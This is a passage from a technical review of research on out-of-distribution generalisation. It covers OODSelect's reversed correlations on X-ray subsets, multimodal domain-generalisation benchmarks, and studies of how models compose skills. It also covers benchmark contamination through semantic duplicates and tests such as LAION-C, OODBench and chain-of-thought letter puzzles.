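| VLCS, photographs from another collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, fourth hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
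| Terra Incognita, new wildlife camera | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole OOD set and −0.60 on the selected 77%. This was the only dataset where the subset with a reversed correlation was clearly more than half of the OOD set. In a preprint, Salaudeen and colleagues wrote that the overall positive correlation is "often" an artefact of combining different kinds of example. In the version published at NeurIPS, they changed this to "can be", which fits the table better.

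### Deployment risk or selection?

An algorithm that searches for reversed examples will tend to find some, so Salaudeen and colleagues used one group of models to choose the examples and another to measure the final correlation. The reversal persisted, though its strength changed, when the two groups had different architectures. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. The examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the selected subsets are not simply the hardest cases.

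This last control is also relevant to wrong labels. If a healthy lung is labelled "finding", a better model is more likely to classify it as healthy and be marked wrong, which produces a negative correlation even without a shortcut. Such images should be among those that good models most often get wrong, so a large number of them would probably have made that correlation negative.

The controls show that the reversal is not an accident of particular models, but they don't show how many patients it affects, because a subset can show the reversal even if most of its patients are unaffected. In the example above, suppose all three models are right on the same 600 of the other patients. Adding those 600 to the 200 with the condition gives a subset of 800, on which model A scores 92.5%, B 90% and C 87%. The relation is still negative and the subset now covers 80% of the hospital's patients, but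 the better models are less accurate only on the original 200. A correlation of −0.60 on 55,000 X-rays is therefore compatible with a much smaller group being at risk.

A hospital also has to recognise which patients belong to such a subset. There is some evidence that the X-ray subsets are medically meaningful. Models with better overall performance did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs, and on those with an enlarged central chest area. But one pleural label applied to 68% of a selected subset and 61% of the full set, a difference too small for a doctor to tell who belongs to the subset. The researchers also had vision and language models describe the subsets in other datasets, but the descriptions were unreliable.

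OODSelect seems most useful for finding groups of cases on which a model might fail. MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* suggests that an organisation that finds a subset where its model performs poorly can use it to improve the model for its own setting. A hospital doing this should first write down a rule for membership, such as "patients with pleural disease", and compare models on new patients who fit the rule and played no part in the search. If the model that is more accurate on familiar data does worse on these patients too, the risk is real. If it does not, the original result partly reflected how the subset was selected.

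### Specialised methods in the 2026 multimodal benchmark

In May 2026, Dong, Li and colleagues returned to DomainBed's question for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* compared plain training with eight specialised methods on six datasets, using the same data splits, optimiser and batch sizes for every method. The researchers tried each method with its default settings and ten random alternatives, and chose among these using held-out data from the training domains. They then retrained the chosen version with two more random seeds and averaged the results. They trained 7,402 networks in total.

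The table gives average percentage accuracy on unseen domains for the versions that used all available inputs. The last column is for a model trained on data from the target domain.

| Task | Plain training | MOOSA | Best specialised method | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in different kitchens | 63.0 | 67.5 | 68.1 | 74.5 |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures | 67.9 | 70.2 | 71.4 | 91.7 |
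| Motor faults under different operating conditions | 69.9 | 78.2 | 78.2 | 99.9 |
| Sentiment in video clips | 65.6 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 75.2 |

Dong and colleagues describe the gains over plain training as "marginal" and stress that no method was best everywhere. MBCD led several of the kitchen comparisons but came last on motor faults. Their figures can be read more favourably, though. Three of the eight methods (MOOSA, CMRF and JAT) beat plain training on all ten averages, counting the versions with only two inputs. MOOSA's lead ranged from 1 to 8 points and averaged 3.5, a larger advantage than any method had on PACS.

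It is harder to say whether this counts in favour of invariance. MOOSA works mainly by training the network on extra tasks, such as reconstructing one kind of input from another, and by balancing the inputs against each other. That could improve accuracy on all data, including familiar data, in which case its gains would fit accuracy on the line. JAT, which trains features to be indistinguishable across domains, gained between 0.5 and 4 points. Telling whether the gains come from invariance or from general improvement would require each method's ID accuracy and its effective robustness, the part of its OOD accuracy that ID accuracy does not predict.

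The last column supports the case for broader data. Under one of the motor's operating conditions, plain training scored 42%, the best specialised method scored 51%, and the model trained on that condition scored 99.8%. No method in the benchmark came close to replacing target data where a team can get it.

### A test with the shifts fixed in advance

Studies that disagree on this question have mostly tested different shifts. Miller and colleagues used many shifts but did not measure how spurious correlations changed in each. OODSelect chooses its subsets using the models' answers. Nastl and Hardt used real-data domains fixed in advance, but did not choose them for known changes in a spurious correlation.

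A better test would start with a list of real changes in use, such as each new hospital's adoption of an X-ray system over the next two years. Before training any model, researchers would record a few suspected shortcuts, such as chest tubes, and measure how strongly each correlates with the diagnosis at the old and new hospitals. They would then train plain and specialised models on the same data with the same tuning budget, and choose among them without using data from the new hospitals. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest natural interventions, such as a pandemic, as suitable shifts. A pandemic can change which patients a hospital sees and how it treats them, and researchers can't time it to favour a method.

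For each new hospital, the researchers would report whether the model with the best ID accuracy was still the best, both overall and for patients with and without tubes. If it usually was, even where the link between tubes and collapsed lungs had weakened sharply, there would be little reason to train for invariance. If specialised models did better where the link had weakened, the researchers would use the frequency of such hospitals to judge whether the gains there outweighed the accuracy lost elsewhere.

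The researchers would also need to know whether an advantage on one shift carries over to others. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) offers a suitable measure, developed for language models. The measure removes the effect of ID performance from the scores on two OOD test sets, then correlates what is left. A clear positive correlation across many pairs of hospitals would suggest a robustness that ID accuracy does not measure. The number of hospitals would matter more than the number of X-rays, because each hospital counts as one observation however many X-rays it supplies.

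## Does composition come from scale, coverage or practice?

Tests at new hospitals are weak evidence of how well a model handles new combinations of known parts. Researchers mostly study these combinations in controlled experiments, where they decide which ones a model sees in training. They disagree about what enables a model to combine known parts in new ways. It may be scale (larger networks and more data), coverage (enough different combinations in the training data) or practice (attempting combined tasks in training that rewards correct answers). A team that picks the wrong explanation may spend money on changes that don't help.

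### More tasks or more examples?

*Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) makes the most direct case for scale. It uses plain networks with no built-in structure for combining parts. Each task is a small hidden network, built by adding up to three of 16 fixed blocks of weights, called modules. The learner receives an input and a description of the task, and must predict the hidden network's output. There are 560 ways to choose three modules from 16, and many more tasks once each module can count for more or less in the sum.

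The networks were trained on some combinations and tested on the rest. They did better as the number of training tasks grew, and the number of training tasks they needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Larger networks also did better when they had enough data, even though they had more capacity to memorise.

Redhardt and colleagues proved that, for a given precision, a network can reproduce any task family of this kind with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. Memorising every task separately would take exponentially many neurons. Training may tend to find the solution that combines modules because it is so much smaller, but the proof does not guarantee that it will.

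In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They trained image networks to name two properties of each picture, such as colour and shape. When each property had three values and training included six of the nine combinations, the networks scored close to 100% on those six. On the other three, accuracy fell by 27% to 95%, although in every dataset accuracy on one property fell by only 3% to 17%. These falls are, if anything, understated, because the researchers used the test scores to pick the best version of each network.

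They then increased the number of images at least fourfold without adding any combinations. Accuracy on unseen combinations was still 60% to 80% lower than on familiar ones.

The second experiment is less surprising than it sounds because each colour appeared with only one shape. In a diagonal dataset like this, a model can predict both colour and shape from colour alone, however many images there are. The experiment shows that more data cannot make up for minimal coverage, but it is weaker evidence about datasets that already contain some variety.

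The two studies agree more than their titles suggest, since both found that a wider range of combinations helps. When Redhardt and colleagues scale up the data, they add distinct tasks, which Uselis and colleagues would call diversity. Redhardt and colleagues also drew fresh examples throughout training, so they did not test whether more examples of the same tasks would have been enough.

### How much coverage is enough?

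Suppose the animal team photographs cows and camels only in pastures and deserts, and wolves and dogs only in snow and on streets. The training set contains all eight pairs within these two groups, so each animal appears in two places and each place appears with two animals, but no pair combines an animal from one group with a place from the other.

Redhardt and colleagues showed that, for their own tasks, such a gap allows two different hidden networks to agree on every training task but disagree on combinations that cross the gap. No learner, whatever its size, can then tell which network is right. Their experiments confirmed that networks fail when a module is missing from training or when the modules fall into separate groups. Rare modules also caused a noticeable drop in performance, but a few unusually common ones did no harm.

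Connected coverage is necessary here but not always sufficient. The image experiment with six of the nine combinations had no missing values and no separate groups, but the networks still failed. As Uselis and colleagues raised the share of combinations in training, the networks changed in stages.

| Share of combinations in training | What the network's internal features are like | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
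|---|---|---|
| under 10% | they do not reliably distinguish the values | about the level of guessing |
| 25% to 75% | they distinguish the values but mix the two properties | 60% to 80% |
| over 75% | the two properties add up | over 90% on most datasets |

The network represents each image as a list of numbers, and "add up" means that, in the last stage, the list for a red square is close to the sum of one list for red and another for square. If the sum were exact, and the lists for different values were sufficiently independent, two combinations per value would be enough to handle all the others. With ten colours and ten shapes, that is 20 combinations out of 100. This works through the same cancellation that gave the cow in the desert from three other pairs.

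Networks trained from scratch reached this arrangement only after seeing most of the grid, so few combinations were left that a team could avoid collecting. Pretraining may help. Uselis and colleagues took the features of CLIP and of DINOv2, another large pretrained image model, and estimated the list for each value from just two combinations. In every dataset, the best model then named at least one property correctly more than 90% of the time, but no model did so for every property. A team that starts from a pretrained model may therefore need to collect fewer combinations, though it should check this separately for each property.

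The two studies still differ in how many of the possible combinations training had to cover. The image networks needed most of them, while the share that Redhardt and colleagues' learners needed shrank as the task family grew. Part of the reason may be that these learners received a description of the task, whereas an image network has to discover colour and shape from pixels. This can't be the whole reason, because the learners also succeeded when the only description was a handful of worked examples. The size of the family probably matters too. A grid of nine cells offers few chances to learn that parts can be swapped, and Uselis and colleagues also got better results when they added more colours and shapes while keeping the number of images fixed.

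### Practising skills and practising chains

Language models get much of their training in multi-step work after pretraining. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model to reproduce worked solutions, while reinforcement learning rewards the model's own successful attempts. Exercises in a single skill are easier to write and check than long tasks that combine several, so it would be convenient if a model that had practised each skill could combine them unaided.

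*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could combine mathematical skills it had learned separately. The study used reinforcement learning to train a model with 7 billion parameters on two skills separately, then gave it problems that needed both. Accuracy on the separate skills often rose above 69%, but accuracy on the combined problems rose by only about 6 percentage points in most cases.

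One pair of skills produced no gain at all. The model had practised finding the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and the real roots of polynomials. It was then tested on problems such as finding the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. The answer is x² + 1, which has no real roots, so a model that listed the real roots of both polynomials (1 for the first, 2 and −2 for the second) would find nothing in common. Sun and colleagues deliberately chose problems that cannot be solved by applying one skill and then the other. Their result therefore shows how hard it is to merge two methods into a new one, which is a stricter test than carrying out familiar steps in a new order.

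*Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied the simpler case of chaining, by linking existing mathematics problems so that the answer to one supplies a number in the next. In one example, the first problem asks for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, and the answer is 7. The second problem originally contained the number 1, which the linked version replaces with Y, defined as 6 less than the first answer.

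A 4-billion-parameter model solved 40.3% of chains of three problems after reinforcement learning on ordinary single problems, and 69.4% after reinforcement learning on linked pairs. If success on each problem were independent, a rise in accuracy from about 74% to 89% per problem would produce the same gain. Better problem-solving could account for part of that rise, since the model also improved on ordinary problems, so the result doesn't necessarily show that it learned a general skill of chaining.

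The controls suggest that the link itself matters. The figures are the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracies on six standard benchmarks, and the training sets were all the same size.

| Training problems | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single problems | 28.1% |
| Two problems in one prompt, with no link | 24.8% |
| Linked pairs, with the first answer supplied | 28.0% |
| Linked pairs | 30.3% |

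Only the version in which the model had to work out the first answer and then use it beat ordinary training. Still, practice on single problems helps somewhat with linked ones. Xu and colleagues also compared a 1.5-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on ordinary problems, and the trained version did 6.6 points better on linked problems and 2.3 points better on ordinary ones.

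Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, compared the two kinds of practice on tasks that apply a series of functions to a string of letters. They started from one model that had learned from worked solutions to three-function tasks, and tested it on four-function combinations it had never seen. It scored 4.8%. Reinforcement learning on single functions raised its score to 14.8%, and the same number of training steps on three-function tasks raised it to 42.6%.

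Three steps are closer to four than one step is, so some of the difference may reflect task length. Another experiment by Kong and colleagues partly addresses this. They removed eight of the 24 functions from the reinforcement learning stage, while the model kept practising three-step tasks with the other sixteen. They then put the eight back, either alone or in combinations. Practising them alone improved accuracy only a little on longer tasks that used them, whereas practising them in combinations restored much of the lost accuracy. The model's extensive practice in chaining other functions therefore did not fully carry over to functions it had practised only alone.

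The same asymmetry appeared in a different kind of task. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on updating data structures, for example by inserting and deleting items in a list. Practice on single operations improved those operations but gave little or no gain on sequences that mixed them. Practice on sequences improved the sequences and left models about as accurate on single operations as direct practice did. The gap was widest in a task with separate branches whose results had to be merged, where models trained on single operations performed them almost perfectly but scored close to zero on longer problems. A small trial with requests that needed several software tools showed the same pattern.

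Practice on combined tasks seems to work largely because it is a form of coverage. The model sees how the output of one step becomes the input of the next, which single exercises don't include. Such practice also has the limits of coverage, since performance improved only modestly when He and colleagues tested the sequence-trained models on tasks that needed new skills.

### Are single skills a prerequisite?

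*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) may seem to contradict these studies. The researchers wrote biographies of invented people. A model memorised some facts in training and was given others in its prompt, and the hard questions needed both. For example, the prompt might name a company's new chief editor, and the question might ask for the occupation of the editor's business partner, which the model had to remember.

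One group of models first learned the two skills separately, through supervised fine-tuning on questions that needed only memory or only the prompt. Another group learned directly from worked answers to questions that needed both. Before any reinforcement learning, the directly trained models scored 76% on new chains of familiar relations, compared with 28% for the models trained on separate skills. Reinforcement learning on the combined questions then greatly improved the models that had learned the skills separately, but barely improved the others. Models that had learned only one of the two skills did not generalise well either.

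The reinforcement learning stage used combined questions throughout, so the study supports teaching single skills first and then giving the model practice in combining them. Single skills alone achieved only 28%. Kong and colleagues similarly conclude that knowledge of the individual skills is "necessary but not sufficient". When they left four functions out of the supervised stage, accuracy after reinforcement learning barely changed on familiar three-step combinations (96% instead of 98%) but fell from 55% to 36% on new ones.

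The disagreement is about what the supervised stage should contain. Cheng and colleagues recommend single skills, but Kong and colleagues got better results from worked solutions that combined skills, even when they tested single functions afterwards.

Overlap between the two stages' training data may explain much of this. Kong and colleagues found that reinforcement learning helped least with new combinations when the supervised stage had already included every combination used in reinforcement learning, and most when the two stages shared none. Cheng and colleagues split one pool of combined questions between the stages for their direct group, so reinforcement learning probably repeated many chains that those models had already learned to imitate. For the separate-skills group, all the combined chains first appeared during reinforcement learning.

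The tests also differ. The advantage of learning separate skills first was clearest on chains with a relation that no training question had used, which goes beyond recombining familiar parts. A team can follow both studies by covering every skill in its worked solutions and reserving many of the combinations for reinforcement learning.

### Why errors grow with length

A model that is nearly perfect at single steps can still fail at almost every long task. The theory in the study of data structures explains how, with a limit on the chance that a model gets a task of T steps wrong:

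chance of failure ≤ C × error rate on single steps

C measures how well single-step practice covers the situations that arise in long tasks. Each situation's ratio is the number of times it is expected to come up in a long task divided by its share of single-step practice, and C is the largest of these ratios. C is never smaller than T, and it equals T only when practice and long tasks contain the same mix of situations.

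A model that gets 1% of single steps wrong will fail at most 30% of 30-step tasks if they contain the same mix of situations as practice, and 26% if its errors are also independent. Suppose instead that one situation, such as deleting from a nearly full table, makes up 0.5% of practice but 10% of the steps in long tasks. C is then at least (30 × 0.1) / 0.005, or 600. A model that always fails in that situation and never elsewhere has a single-step accuracy of 99.5% in practice. Only 0.9³⁰, or 4%, of 30-step tasks avoid that situation, so the model fails on the other 96%.

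Some situations never occur in single-step practice. In a task with branches, the model may have to choose between two operations that are both ready, or merge two earlier results. Even perfect accuracy on single operations therefore doesn't guarantee that the model can complete the whole task.

Longer tasks require a lower error rate per step, even when every situation is familiar. If errors are independent, keeping the task failure rate below 10% requires an error rate of about 0.35% per step for 30 steps and 0.035% for 300. Any fixed error rate above zero becomes too high once the task is long enough, unless the model can notice and repair its mistakes. The harness that splits a long document among fresh model calls reduces the coverage problem by keeping each call similar to the ones in training, but the error rate per call must still be low.

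The theory also explains why practice on whole tasks carries over to single steps. If a wrong first step always ruins the final answer, a model that fails on 10% of whole tasks can get at most 10% of first steps wrong. Training on whole tasks therefore also trains the individual steps, but training on steps alone doesn't directly train the transitions between them.

### Composing without writing the steps down

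The language models in these reinforcement learning studies could write out their working. Once a model has written an intermediate result, it can read that result back, and the next step becomes a simple question. Composition is harder within a single *forward pass*, one run through the network's layers to produce the next piece of text, because the model has to find the intermediate result and use it before writing anything.

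*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) includes what may be the simplest possible test of two-step retrieval. Each prompt lists the birth years of three people and matches each of three others to one of them born in the same year. The model must then find the birth year of someone in the second group, which takes two steps. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time. Allen-Zhu trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens (pieces of text), and none reliably beat guessing. The 8-billion-parameter Transformers came closest, at about 50%, but most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

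With the same amount of unrelated text, the Transformers recalled a stated birth year at least 99.5% of the time, so looking up a single fact was not the difficulty. If both look-ups in the two-step question were that easy, doing one after the other would succeed about 99% of the time. Allen-Zhu tested the models straight after pretraining, before any training in reasoning, so the result doesn't show how well they would do after learning to write out the steps. He recommends including examples of such reasoning early in pretraining, because the skill may be hard to add later.

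Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, looked inside a much smaller model for the cause of a similar failure. Their model stores the facts in its weights instead of reading them from the prompt, so their explanation may not apply to Allen-Zhu's result. They trained an eight-layer Transformer on invented facts of the form "A's teacher is B" and "B's employer is C". The training data contained every fact on its own, but two-step questions ("Who employs A's teacher?") used only some of the facts. The table shows the results on new two-step questions. A "practised" fact is one from the group used in two-step training questions.

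| First fact | Second fact | Result on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| practised | practised | perfect accuracy after long training |
| not practised | practised | clear improvement, later in training |
| practised | not practised | close to guessing |
| not practised | not practised | close to guessing |

The first step did not limit the model's performance. By the fifth layer, the model had identified B as A's teacher. Zhang and colleagues replaced its internal representation of B with one taken from an unrelated fact about B. As training went on, the model increasingly gave the right final answer despite the swap, so it had learned a representation of B that did not depend on the question.

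The problem was in the upper layers. When the model learns "B's employer is C" as a separate fact, its lower layers find C and its upper layers only convert C into an output. In a two-step question, the lower layers find B, so the upper layers have to look up B's employer, which they never learned to do for facts seen only on their own. In support of this account, the upper layers' processing of single facts was close to a simple linear conversion, whereas two-step questions required something more complicated.

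Training the model's upper layers to look up single facts from internal representations greatly improved performance on the failing cases. Sharing weights between the top four and bottom four layers and running the model twice let it succeed on all four kinds of question, because the second run could use the same look-up mechanism as the first.

This is also a coverage problem, but training has to cover each fact in the position where it will be used. The model could recall B's employer when the question started with B, but not when that fact was the second step. Writing down "B" avoids the difficulty because B then enters the network at the first layer, like any other word.

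### Which results may not hold for larger models

None of these experiments trained a frontier system. The networks that needed three quarters of all combinations were ordinary image classifiers trained from scratch. Cheng and colleagues used models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, and the comparison of single operations with sequences used models with 4 to 8 billion. The second-step bottleneck was found in an eight-layer network. The exact percentages are unlikely to carry over to frontier systems, which are far larger and have had much more varied training.

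The study of linked mathematics problems offers the best evidence about model size, because it ran the same test on four models. The table gives accuracy on chains of three problems.

| Model size | Trained on single problems | Trained on linked pairs | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% | 29.1 |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% | 27.3 |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% | 10.3 |
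| 30 billion, partly active | 58.5% | 78.4% | 19.9 |

The last model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, so its total size is not comparable with the others. Among the first three, the larger models handled chains better without special practice and gained less from it. This suggests that a frontier model may need much less practice with chains of this kind, though three sizes are too few for a forecast. Size may also matter for the two-step birth-year question, where only the largest Transformers did better than guessing.

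The logical results hold for models of any size. A larger model still cannot tell from a diagonal dataset which of two cues matters, and it cannot find a link between two groups of parts if its training data contains none, though it may have learned the link in pretraining. Small errors accumulate over long tasks in any model that cannot correct them, but a lower error rate lets the model go further before it fails.

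## What is out-of-distribution for a model trained on the web?

A model pretrained on the web may have been trained on the cases meant to test it, such as photos of cows in deserts, so a high score can reflect either generalisation or earlier exposure. Developers of leading models rarely publish their training data, and a collection of billions of images is hard to search even when it is public.

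The web also contains almost every kind of photograph at least occasionally, so few realistic images lie outside its support. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, give the example of ImageNet-C, a standard robustness test that adds noise, blur and compression errors to ImageNet photographs. These corruptions are new to a model that has seen only clean ImageNet photographs, but LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, contains plenty of noisy and blurred pictures. For a model trained on LAION-400M, ImageNet-C is therefore close to an ID test. So the diverse training data that Fang and colleagues credited for CLIP's robustness may have taught CLIP a general skill, or may only have included the test conditions.

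### Duplicates in different words

Developers of language models usually look for test questions in their training data by searching for matching strings of text. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, 2026) searched instead for *semantic duplicates*, training examples that pose the same task in different words. They used Olmo 3, whose training data is public. For each test question, they retrieved the most similar passages from 1% of the model's pretraining data and all of its later training data, then had another model judge which were duplicates.

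Every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate. So did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming-contest site. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. One of the training datasets contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of a set of logic puzzles. The Olmo team has since fixed this error.

To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and tested it on both halves. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on each half. When duplicates made up 4 in 10,000 training examples, which they estimate is the natural rate, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points. Accuracy on related benchmarks mostly did not improve.

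Spiesberger and colleagues call this "shallow generalization". It is ordinary ID generalisation, because the duplicates act as extra training examples from the benchmark's own distribution. The model does learn something, but its score overstates how well it reasons outside that distribution.

The evidence on transfer is weaker than the evidence on duplicates. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the benchmark used to check for transfer from MuSR, which could have hidden a small gain. The researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched, so the experiment shows that contamination can inflate a score, but not that it had inflated Olmo 3's own score on MuSR.

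### Distortions that are rare on the web

For images, Li and colleagues tried to restore the distinction by inventing distortions that would be rare even on the web. "Mosaic", for example, rebuilds a photograph from small pictures of similar colour, and "Stickers" covers it with patches of other images. They applied six distortions at five strengths to 4,368 ImageNet photographs in 16 broad classes such as dog, boat and chair. The distortions change the image but not its correct label, so this is a covariate shift.

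They tested 58 vision models and 19 people, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds in a laboratory. The last column of the table compares the best model with the best person. The middle columns come from a separate experiment, in which Li and colleagues fine-tuned one large model on more than 336,000 other photographs with the same distortions.

| Distortion | Accuracy before fine-tuning | After | Best model against best person |
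|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% | similar |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% | similar |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% | similar |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% | model far ahead |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% | model far ahead |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% | model far ahead |

Only a few years earlier, people had done far better than models on tests of this kind, and they still beat every model on the strongest version of the vertical lines. The best models also seem to succeed in a different way from people. Models and people scored between 0 and 0.4 on a scale where 1 means that two observers make mistakes on exactly the same images and 0 means that they agree no more than chance would predict.

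Li and colleagues give three reasons to think that LAION-C is further from web data than ImageNet-C is. They easily found web images that resemble ImageNet-C's distortions. LAION-C is about 70 units from LAION's images on a measure of distance between image features, while ImageNet-C is about 40 units from them. Models also score lower on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C.

The lower scores are the weakest of the three pieces of evidence, because a test can be hard without being unfamiliar. Li and colleagues made LAION-C hard on purpose. They chose more complex distortions after finding that models handled simple ones well, and they set the highest strength so that either people or a standard model could do no better than chance. The feature distance is better evidence, but it shows only that LAION-C is less like web data than ImageNet-C is. Images like those in LAION-C could still appear on the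 web.

The fine-tuning experiment separates the two explanations better, although Li and colleagues ran it to check that the images were solvable. They kept the test images fixed and changed the training data, as Koh and colleagues did with the slides from a fifth hospital. Training on similar images raised accuracy on Stickers by 43 points, so much of the difficulty came from unfamiliarity. The 33% of images the model still got wrong may be hard for other reasons.

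### Making CLIP forget

Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets. They gave each dataset an OOD score based on how much its images and class names differed from ImageNet's. The fine-tuned model tended to do worse on datasets with higher scores (correlation −0.76). The image part of the score had almost no correlation with performance by itself (−0.10), while the class-name part had a correlation of −0.61. New categories therefore seem to have mattered more than new visual styles.

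But these scores measure distance from ImageNet, and CLIP had already learned from 400 million web images. Images can look nothing like those in ImageNet and still be common on the web. The result shows that fine-tuning on ImageNet helps less with data further from ImageNet, but it provides little evidence about data that CLIP had never seen.

The second test tried to remove some of CLIP's earlier exposure. Son and colleagues trained CLIP on DomainNet, a collection of photographs, paintings, clip art and sketches, until its internal features for these images were hard to tell apart from those for random noise. At the same time, they trained it on 595,000 captioned images to preserve its general knowledge. The table compares the resulting model with the original CLIP and with a version that had only the captioned-image training.

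| Test images | Original CLIP | Captioned images only | With unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet clip art | 64.3% | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| DomainNet quick drawings | 12.1% | 8.2% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet photographs | 54.2% | 52.0% | 48.8% |
| Average of the 33 datasets | 51.1% | 49.7% | 45.5% |

Average accuracy on the 33 datasets, which did not include DomainNet, fell by 5.6 points, of which unlearning accounted for 4.2. This would be expected if CLIP's earlier exposure to such styles had helped it on other datasets. However, unlearning also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs by 3.2 points, so it may have damaged the model more generally. CLIP also still recognised 53% of the clip art after unlearning, so it is not equivalent to a model that never saw that style.

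Retraining the model without the style is a cleaner test, but it takes a lot of compute. Son and colleagues cite an experiment by Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2024), who retrained CLIP on natural images only. Its OOD performance fell to about the level of models trained on ImageNet alone, which is stronger evidence that much of CLIP's advantage on these tests came from seeing similar styles in training.

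### Unfamiliar or merely hard?

When nobody can search the training data, researchers can use models to pick out unusual cases. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used everyday photographs and street scenes in which people had already labelled the objects. Two models, CLIP and BLIP-2, scored how well each label fitted its image. A label became a candidate if its score was very low or if a different label scored higher. Candidates that both models flagged went into a "hard" set, and those that only one flagged went into a "simple" set. People then checked a sample.

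The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an image contains a given object, so guessing gives 50%. GPT-4o answered 92% of the ordinary questions correctly, 73% of the simple set and 65% of the hard set. Most of the ten models tested lost 20 to 30 points between the ordinary questions and the hard set. (All ten are well behind the best models of late 2026.)

These cases are probably not unfamiliar in the usual sense. Lin and colleagues count an object as OOD if it has an odd form or if it is in the picture but is not part of the main subject. A spoon at the edge of a kitchen photograph would qualify, though such spoons are common in images on the web. They argue that captions rarely mention such objects, so models learn only a weak link between the word and the object. That is a reasonable explanation of why models miss these objects, but "weakly learned" describes them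 better than "out-of-distribution".

The statistical evidence does not settle whether these cases are OOD either. For models with public training data, Lin and colleagues found that very few of the selected image-label pairs had a match in the training data, but a fresh set of ordinary photographs might also have few matches. For models with private data, they treat the drop in accuracy as evidence that the cases are OOD, but any set of hard questions would produce such a drop. A half-hidden bicycle can be difficult even for a model trained on millions of them. Some of the tested models, such as LLaVA-NeXT, also use CLIP to process images, so they may share the blind spots that led to these cases being selected.

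The comparison used for LAION-C would help here too. If training on similar examples brought accuracy close to 92%, the cases were probably unfamiliar. If it made little difference, they were probably just hard, and a team would do better to look for sharper images or a stronger model. When the object was present, LLaVA-NeXT recognised it 84% of the time in ordinary cases and 41% in the hard set. Whatever the cause, a miss rate that high would be a serious problem in a system that has to notice cyclists.

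### Starting from known data

Researchers can avoid the uncertainty by training a model from scratch on data they made themselves. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, by Zhao and colleagues, does this to test *chain-of-thought* reasoning, in which a model writes out its intermediate steps. It uses the letter puzzles described earlier, which have two operations. "Shift" moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, and "rotate" moves the first letter to the end. The study defines four levels of novelty.

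| Level | Example of training | Example of test | Fully correct | Average distance from the right text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | shift, shift | shift, shift | 100% | 0 |
| New combination | shift, shift; shift, rotate; rotate, shift | rotate, rotate | 0.01% | 0.13 |
| Partly OOD | shift, shift | shift, rotate | 0% | 0.17 |
| Fully OOD | shift, shift | rotate, rotate | 0% | 0.30 |

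A response counted as fully correct only if both the working and the answer were right. By that measure, performance collapsed at the first step away from the training data. The last column, which counts how many characters would have to change, shows performance declining more gradually.

In the new-combination test, the models' intermediate steps were always right but their final answers were almost always wrong. Models trained only on "shift, rotate" and tested on "rotate, shift" gave the right answer every time with the wrong working, because the order of these two operations does not affect the result (APPL becomes CCYN either way). Checking only the answers would have suggested that these models had generalised perfectly.

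Changes in length and format also hurt performance. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, and often added or dropped letters to get back to four. Inserting, deleting or replacing a single item in the prompt also lowered accuracy, with insertions lowering it most. Fine-tuning on examples of the unseen operations quickly fixed the failures on new combinations, though these examples made up only about 0.015% of the data.

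Zhao and colleagues support their account with a theorem that bounds test error using the total variation distance. The theorem does not predict the failures, because the bound is useless when the test contains only cases that never occur in training, as with the beach photographs.

The study offers some evidence that its findings are not limited to small models. The models trained from scratch ranged from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters and behaved alike, and two existing models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, showed similar trends after fine-tuning on the puzzles. The narrow training data seems a bigger limitation than model size. Training on two operations and at most three combinations of them does little to teach a model that operations are interchangeable, and studies of composition have found that a wider variety of combinations helps. A frontier model, by contrast, has been trained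 on an enormous variety of procedures. The experiment shows that writing out the steps does not by itself enable a model to handle a new combination, but it does not show how often a frontier model is given a task this far from its training data. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that undisclosed training data makes this hard to measure.

### Games made to be new

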